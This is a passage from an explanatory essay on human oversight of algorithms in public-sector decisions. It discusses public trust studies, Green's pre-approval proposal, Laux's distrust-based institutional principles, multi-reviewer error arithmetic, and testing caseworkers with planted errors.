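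The police also agreed to audit all cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. They will inform a prosecutor if they find an arrest without independent evidence, according to WFIN's *Man gets $300K settlement after wrongful accusation; cops change facial recognition technology*. The audit could help people who never sued. But the police are correcting their own mistakes, and they agreed to do so more than four years after the arrest.

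### What people think when they hear that a human is involved

Naomi Aoki's online experiment, published in 2021, is the best-known evidence that people trust AI more when told that a human remains involved. The paper's title, as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, refers to the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop". Most later studies have similar results, although they measure different things.

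In an experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich, participants read about decisions that EU politicians made alone, that an algorithm made alone, or that politicians passed after an algorithm suggested them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that participants consistently saw decisions by the algorithm alone as illegitimate, but rated AI more favourably when it supported politicians. These were political decisions, so the result may not apply to decisions about parking permits or benefit claims. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise found, in three British studies of public-sector decisions, that people wanted AI to advise human decision-makers and not to decide by itself.

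Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the UK to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits that differed in several respects, including accuracy, cost, the right of appeal and the amount of human involvement. More human involvement tended to make a system more acceptable, but had less influence on whether people thought it fair. For parking permits, participants preferred less human involvement when officials had a lot of discretion, perhaps because they thought these decisions did not need personal judgement.

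The researchers also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of systems with other faults, such as inaccuracy or limited appeals, but found little evidence that it did. Accuracy and a right of appeal made participants see systems as fairer and more acceptable. This is encouraging because it suggests that the public does not treat human involvement as a substitute for a system that works. But participants knew how accurate each system was, whereas claimants rarely do and may have only an assurance that an official checks every case.

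In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers, explains why the assurance of human oversight is so effective. A human can make an unfamiliar process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays with a phone. People also expect a human to catch mistakes, consider their circumstances, listen to their objections, explain the result and take responsibility for it. Failed oversight makes these expectations false. For example, a claimant who hopes to persuade an official is wasting her time if he cannot change the result.

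How people react also depends on what else they hear. In the survey experiment *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), describing the benefits of AI in routine tasks raised trust in government compared with management by humans alone, but made participants feel less in control. Trust fell when the researchers drew attention to the risks of delegating work to AI. General reassurance may do little for trust by itself. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI hardly affected trust. People's existing attitudes to government, AI and privacy were better predictors.

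*Power in the Loop*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, examines China's Health Code, which helped to decide who had to quarantine during the pandemic. The researchers asked people to imagine being ordered to quarantine when they were confident that they posed no risk. Contrary to the usual result, respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable if officials had been involved than if a big-data model had made it alone. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate. Communist Party members were more likely to prefer human involvement.

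The researchers suggest that disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while party members expected to benefit from officials' discretion. Fear of criticising officials might have affected some answers, but it would probably have made people more favourable to human involvement. The finding may not apply to democracies, although people there can have bad experiences with officials too. Trust may rise on average while falling among the people officials have treated worst.

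### Would officials do better alone?

Criticism of failed oversight can make decisions made without AI look better than they were. Caseworkers overlooked payslips and judges treated similar defendants differently long before they used risk scores. Nobody recorded most of these errors, and a claimant who met a prejudiced official could not find out what another official would have decided.

A program could treat people more equally than officials do. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 eligible claimants. Officials working alone wrongly refuse 40 people in the first group and 100 in the second, while a program wrongly refuses 30 in each. Someone from the second group would have good reason to prefer the program, and might regard a right to see an official as a danger. Human review could also bring back the inequality if reviewers are more willing to correct errors in the first group.

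A program's bias can also be easier to remove, because an agency can correct one program for everybody at once instead of changing the habits of 500 caseworkers one at a time. In-Mind summarises research in which human involvement tended to make decisions less accurate where AI performed better than people. On that evidence, an authority that insists on human review may be putting a principle that claimants do not share ahead of their interests.

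This argument is strong where the program has proved more accurate and fairer in the office that will use it. It is much weaker if the agency has only the supplier's figures, or if the program learned from the decisions of the same prejudiced officials. It also concerns only some of the requirements for legitimacy. An accurate program may still leave a claimant without reasons for the decision or a chance to reply, although an agency could provide both without having an official review every case. Comparisons of the program, the officials and the two together should therefore cover all six requirements.

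### Is there a right to a human decision?

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Green cites, doubts with good reason that people should have a general right to have humans make decisions about them. Such a right would cover tax calculations as well as prison sentences, and officials would spend time on sums that a computer does better. If people had to request a human decision, those who write confident letters or expect sympathy from officials would probably do so most often. The Chinese party members who favoured human involvement may have expected such sympathy.

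Green contrasts this with an argument he attributes to Reuben Binns, that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical questions and context. Individual justice means deciding a case on its own circumstances. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a student who keeps failing her assignments. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would mark her down. A teacher who talks to her may discover that she has a learning disability or cares for her siblings at home, and can extend a deadline or change the form of assessment.

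The example is less decisive now that a language model can also ask a student about her circumstances. If individual justice only required someone or something to consider the facts, a good enough model could provide it.

There are still two reasons for a human to make these decisions. When an official accepts an excuse that no rule mentions, she decides what the public may fairly expect of a person in that position. She is making policy on a small scale, and in a democracy whoever does that should answer to the public. Corrêa and colleagues add that, so far, only people can compensate a victim or be deterred by the threat of liability. An agency could partly address this concern by making a senior official answerable for all of a program's decisions. But an official who answers for a million decisions has not considered any claimant's excuse, and can usually explain only the policy.

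Empathy also carries a risk, because officials may feel more of it for people who resemble them. A teacher who extends one student's deadline should be prepared to do the same for a student she likes less who is in a similar position. Officials can reduce this risk by recording why they made an exception and applying the same reason in later cases. The record also lets a reviewer check whether they did.

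These arguments support a narrower right to a human decision than the one Huq doubts. It would cover decisions in which the law leaves room for judgement about a person's circumstances and a mistake would do serious harm, such as sentencing or taking a child into care. It would not cover a benefit calculation in which the law fixes every step, because the claimant mainly needs an accurate result and a quick way to correct errors in her data. The right would also have to guarantee an official who can hear the person, understand the case and change the outcome. If a social worker approves every recommendation the system makes to remove a child, the parent formally receives a human decision, but nobody has judged her family's circumstances.

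## Proposals for oversight that expects overseers to fail

A law can give people the right to an official who hears them, understands their case and can change the outcome, but it cannot guarantee that the official will do any of this. Two proposals therefore assume that overseers will often fail. Green wants agencies to prove that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. Laux wants to design institutions so that one overseer's failure does less damage and someone else is likely to notice it.

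### Proof before adoption

Green proposes a procedure he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency writes a report justifying the algorithm and the role it has planned for its staff. The public or an elected body then reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green would require this only where mistakes could have serious consequences.

The report must first address whether the agency should use an algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses entirely, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trust should rest on rigorous tests of the algorithm's accuracy and fairness, and on open access to its code, training data and development process. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, it can largely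 make the decision itself, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. By this standard, a program could calculate a tax from fixed rates, but judges should not use a secret risk score in sentencing.

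Where people and an algorithm would work together, the agency also needs evidence about how they perform together. Green suggests starting with experiments on lay volunteers, which are quick and can expose basic problems, and then repeating them with the officials who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring its staff, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one ethnic group. None of the 41 policies he reviewed required tests of people and algorithms together before launch. He would have everyone assume that an agency's oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does.

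His model for local approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The department publishes a report on the technology's uses, impacts and governance, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before deciding. State and federal agencies could follow the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency took the comments into account.

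Tests before launch are most useful for finding reviewers who cannot recognise errors or whose software does not let them correct them. They are less likely to reveal wrong incentives, because a volunteer in an experiment has no manager counting completed files. The approval procedure affects the incentives of the agency's leaders, who would find it harder to blame a caseworker after vouching for the evidence themselves. However, the proposal concentrates on first-order oversight, so an agency could prove that its caseworkers catch errors without showing that its appeals work.

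Approval can also become a formality, because councillors who approve reports are in a similar position to caseworkers who approve refusals. They may lack the statistical knowledge to question the evidence, receive a long report just before the vote, or hesitate to reject a system the city has already bought. A legislature could reduce these risks by requiring the vote before the agency signs a contract and by setting in advance the share of errors that reviewers must catch. It could also make each approval expire after two years unless the agency publishes new results. Agencies might still avoid the procedure by describing a system as low-stakes, so someone outside the agency should decide which systems it covers.

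### Institutions designed around distrust

Laux takes his central idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democratic government partly because its institutions do not take officials' honesty or ability for granted. Elections, independent courts and divided powers protect the public against officials who are bad at their jobs. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for the oversight of AI. The table shows which order of oversight each principle applies to, which failures Laux expects it to reduce, and its main drawback.

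| Principle | Order | Failures it may reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Both | Lack of competence, wrong incentives | Testing and reporting |
| Periodical mandates | Second | Wrong incentives | Lost expertise |
| Collective decisions | Both | Wrong incentives, sometimes lack of competence | More reviewers |
| Limited competence of institutions | Second | Wrong incentives, sometimes lack of competence | Gaps between bodies |
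| Justiciability and accountability | Both | Lack of competence, wrong incentives | Litigation and defensive decisions |
| Transparency | Both | Lack of competence, wrong incentives | Collecting and explaining the data |

Justification resembles Green's report, but Laux extends it to auditors and other second-order overseers. A Dutch case shows why an authority needs evidence of human oversight as well as a policy. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) asked the tax administration for a plan on how it selects taxpayers as risks. One condition was that a selection should have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention, in which a person can really influence the outcome and does not just approve it. The regulator was concerned that the administration did not always provide such intervention, or could not show that it did.

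Periodical mandates limit how long an auditor can work with the same organisation, which reduces the risk of capture. Suppose an auditor needs a year to understand a county's child-welfare model. If she serves for two years, she spends half her time learning, but if she serves for six, she has longer to become friendly with the supplier. A three-person team could replace one member every two years, so that each serves for six years but a newcomer regularly examines the model. Laux himself suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of competence.

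The principle of "limited competence of institutions" limits each overseer's legal powers so that none has the last word on everything. Ministers treated the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report as evidence that Robodebt was lawful, although no court had ruled on income averaging. If the law had required the Ombudsman to refer doubts about legality to a court, the report would have been harder to misuse. But dividing powers can leave problems that no body has the authority to solve. Laux suggests that competition between providers of oversight could raise standards, but if agencies choose their own auditors, the auditors may compete to be lenient. A national audit office could prevent this by assigning auditors to agencies.

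Justiciability means people can challenge failed oversight in court. A housing-benefit claimant could then argue both that the agency had miscalculated her income and that nobody had considered her payslips. Laux also considers making overseers liable for harm they cause intentionally or through negligence. Liability might discourage carelessness, but it could also lead officials to make whichever decision is safest for themselves, as judges may do when they detain defendants.

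An authority would have to be transparent about its overseers as well as its system. It would have to disclose whether human involvement is real, publish its test results in terms lay people can understand, and say whether its overseers use AI themselves. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux compared human oversight to a "hall of mirrors" because agents work so fast that people need other AI tools to monitor them. If an agent misreads a payslip and the caseworker checks its work with a second model that makes the same mistake, the check does not protect the claimant.

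None of the six principles directly gives an overseer the power to change a decision. Australia could publish the evidence for its aged-care algorithm, rotate the auditors and allow appeals against every result, but assessors would still have to accept funding levels they considered wrong. The EDPS includes Laux's principles among its practical approaches but cites research suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. For example, a panel of three caseworkers will not correct many wrong refusals if all three have learned that their office prefers to refuse.

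### When a second reviewer helps

The best-known form of collective decision is the "four-eyes" principle, under which a second person checks a decision. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, from a parallel check, in which both decide without knowing the other's view. A sequential check suits cases that allow time for reflection, but the second reviewer may simply agree with the first. A parallel check avoids this influence but requires both reviewers to do the full work.

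The result also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. In the earlier example, the program is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and each reviewer independently corrects 40% of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes 3% of the correct ones.

| Arrangement | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 320 | 561 | 741 |
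| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 80 | 9 | 429 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 176 | 25 | 349 |

Requiring a majority of three reviewers to override the program gives the best results. Letting either of two reviewers override it catches the most errors but gives the worst results, because twice as many people can spoil a correct output. Requiring both to agree prevents nearly all of these mistakes but leaves most of the program's errors in place.

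These figures support Laux's criticism of the EU's draft AI Act. The draft required at least two people to confirm matches made by remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, but did not explain why two were better than one. Laux argued that if the purpose was to improve overseers' competence, the draft should have required at least three people, because combining two people's judgements almost never makes them more accurate.

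The calculation assumes that reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If two police officers both find it hard to distinguish Black faces, they will often accept the same false match. If they always make the same decisions, the second officer changes nothing. An authority should therefore choose reviewers with different training or experience, and test whether their mistakes differ. Even then, paying three reviewers may be worthwhile for decisions about custody but not for small benefit payments.

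### Testing overseers with planted errors

Records of ordinary work rarely show how well overseers perform. The EDPS describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like any override rate, this figure does not show whether officers were right to overrule the system in the other 5%.

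Security staff who screen bags by X-ray already face a better test, called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fictional dangerous items to their screens at unpredictable intervals. The screeners learn immediately whether they spotted or missed each one. This measures their performance and helps keep them alert during long uneventful periods.

A benefits agency could do something similar with old claims for which experienced officials have agreed on the correct outcome. It would give some of these claims a wrong output and the rest a correct one, then mix them into the caseworkers' normal files. Without the correct outputs, a caseworker who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The agency would have to stop the test files before any letter or payment went out.

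Suppose caseworkers review 200 test files with wrong outputs and 200 with correct ones. They fix 120 of the errors and wrongly change eight of the correct outputs, so review raises accuracy in the test from 50% to 78%. But if only 5% of outputs are wrong in normal work, the same caseworkers would fix 300 errors in every 10,000 cases and introduce 380. The agency must therefore adjust the test results for how often the program is wrong in normal work, or it may conclude that review greatly improves accuracy when it actually reduces it.

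Eight spoiled files are also too few to show whether review does more good than harm, which it would if the true rate were below about 3.2%. The rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 8%. With 2,000 correct files and the same 4% rate, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 5%. At five minutes per file, reading them would take 24 caseworkers a day. A national agency could spare the staff, but a small town might have to share the work with others that use the same program.

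The agency should then compare the caseworkers alone, the program alone and the two together on similar claims. Suppose the caseworkers are right in 90% of cases, the program in 95% and the two together in 94.2%. The combination passes Green's test because the program improves human decisions, but the program would do slightly better alone. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding kind of effective oversight, in which people correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone well enough that the combination outperforms both the person and the system. They also count oversight as effective if people catch errors or can take over safely when the system fails. The agency should decide which of these it expects before it sees the results, because an official who is there to take over when the program fails does not have to outperform it on ordinary claims.

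Second-order overseers need testing too. An audit office could give its staff a database of 10,000 decisions containing a known fault, such as double-counted salaries after an employer changes its name, and see who finds it. A complaints body could mix old cases with known outcomes into its queue.

Researchers have used planted errors in medicine. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions, some of which were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending used tasks closer to office work. Published results for public officials in their own offices are much harder to find.

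In the podcast, Laux explained why checklists are more attractive than tests. A manager can give an overseer two pages of warnings that bias is bad and tick a box to record that she has been instructed. Testing whether she follows the instructions is slow and expensive. He also said that the International Organization for Standardization was writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing it. Without a common standard, offices are likely to oversee AI differently. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026), Britain's data-protection regulator, noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

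### Cases without an agreed right answer

To plant an error, someone must know the correct answer. This is easy when a program has counted a salary twice but much harder when people disagree about fairness. Laux gives the example of a recruitment system whose developer considers it fair if the less successful group is selected at least 80% as often as the more successful one. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system suggests interviewing four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so an overseer who follows the rule should object, but her supervisor may reply that three and four are roughly the same.

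Ali Shah, who leads Accenture's work on responsible AI, objected in the same discussion that companies no longer leave such thresholds to technical teams, but start from the organisation's goals and values. That is sensible for a project, but in a public authority it only moves the disagreement to the council or legislature. Laux has also warned that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values, for instance when an authority reports that it has met a threshold that nobody outside it accepted.

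An agency can still test for some kinds of unfairness without settling on a definition. It could give reviewers pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's name and check whether they correct the same error equally often. Hardly anyone would defend a large difference between groups. For questions such as whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment, several experienced officials could decide each case independently, and the agency could use as tests only the cases on which nearly all of them agreed. This would show whether reviewers recognise clear mistakes, but it would not cover the difficult cases, which are often the reason for having a human decide.

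### Reform, prohibition or full automation

Better oversight is worth pursuing only if the system would be acceptable when it worked. The AP warns that the many questions about human intervention can distract an organisation from the possibility that the decision itself is unethical. One way to check is to imagine that every output is correct. For facial recognition, that would resolve objections to false matches but not to mass surveillance.

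If a use of AI would be objectionable even with a perfectly accurate system, that is an argument for prohibiting it. Green reports that several American jurisdictions have banned their police forces from using facial recognition or predictive policing. The EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. Legislatures often prefer a compromise. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked it to ban several uses of AI. The proposal prohibited some practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, but allowed most of the uses the organisations had highlighted, classing them as high-risk and requiring safeguards such as human oversight.

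Bans also have drawbacks. London's facial recognition trials led officers to eight people they were looking for, and a ban would have prevented those matches along with the false ones. A ban can also leave decisions to officials whose errors nobody measures. If the main objection is inaccuracy, a temporary ban may be fairer, because the agency could end it by producing the evidence Green wants.

Full automation may be the better choice where tests show that reviewers make a sound program worse. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* says that whether full automation is riskier than decision support depends on the circumstances. It notes that reviewers can bring human bias back into an automated process and may need to see more of a person's private data. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that a 2025 British act allows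 fully automated decisions in more situations, except where they involve especially sensitive categories of personal data.

Removing the reviewer makes second-order oversight much more important. According to the ICO's guidance, data-protection law lets people subject to a fully automated decision obtain an explanation, put their side, contest the decision and have a human review it. The regulator also expects organisations to record these challenges, change a system if they often have to reverse its decisions, and suspend it if necessary after grave or frequent mistakes. But few people appeal, so a right to contest the decision is not enough. An agency could keep paying existing claimants until they have had a chance to respond, and check a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is lower.

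An authority can use different oversight arrangements for different outcomes. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment in which a manager carefully weighs up a successful candidate's application but rejects another with one click because of a low automated score. A benefits agency could instead give more time to possible refusals. Reviewing 10,000 claims for five minutes each takes about 833 hours. If the program approved 8,000 claims by itself and recommended refusing 2,000, the same hours would allow 25 minutes for each possible refusal, enough to read the payslips and telephone the claimant. Some people would receive money they were not entitled to, and the agency would need to sample the approvals to estimate how many. This arrangement would be too dangerous in child protection, where leaving a child in a violent home can do as much harm as taking one from a safe home,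 so officials need time to review both kinds of recommendation.
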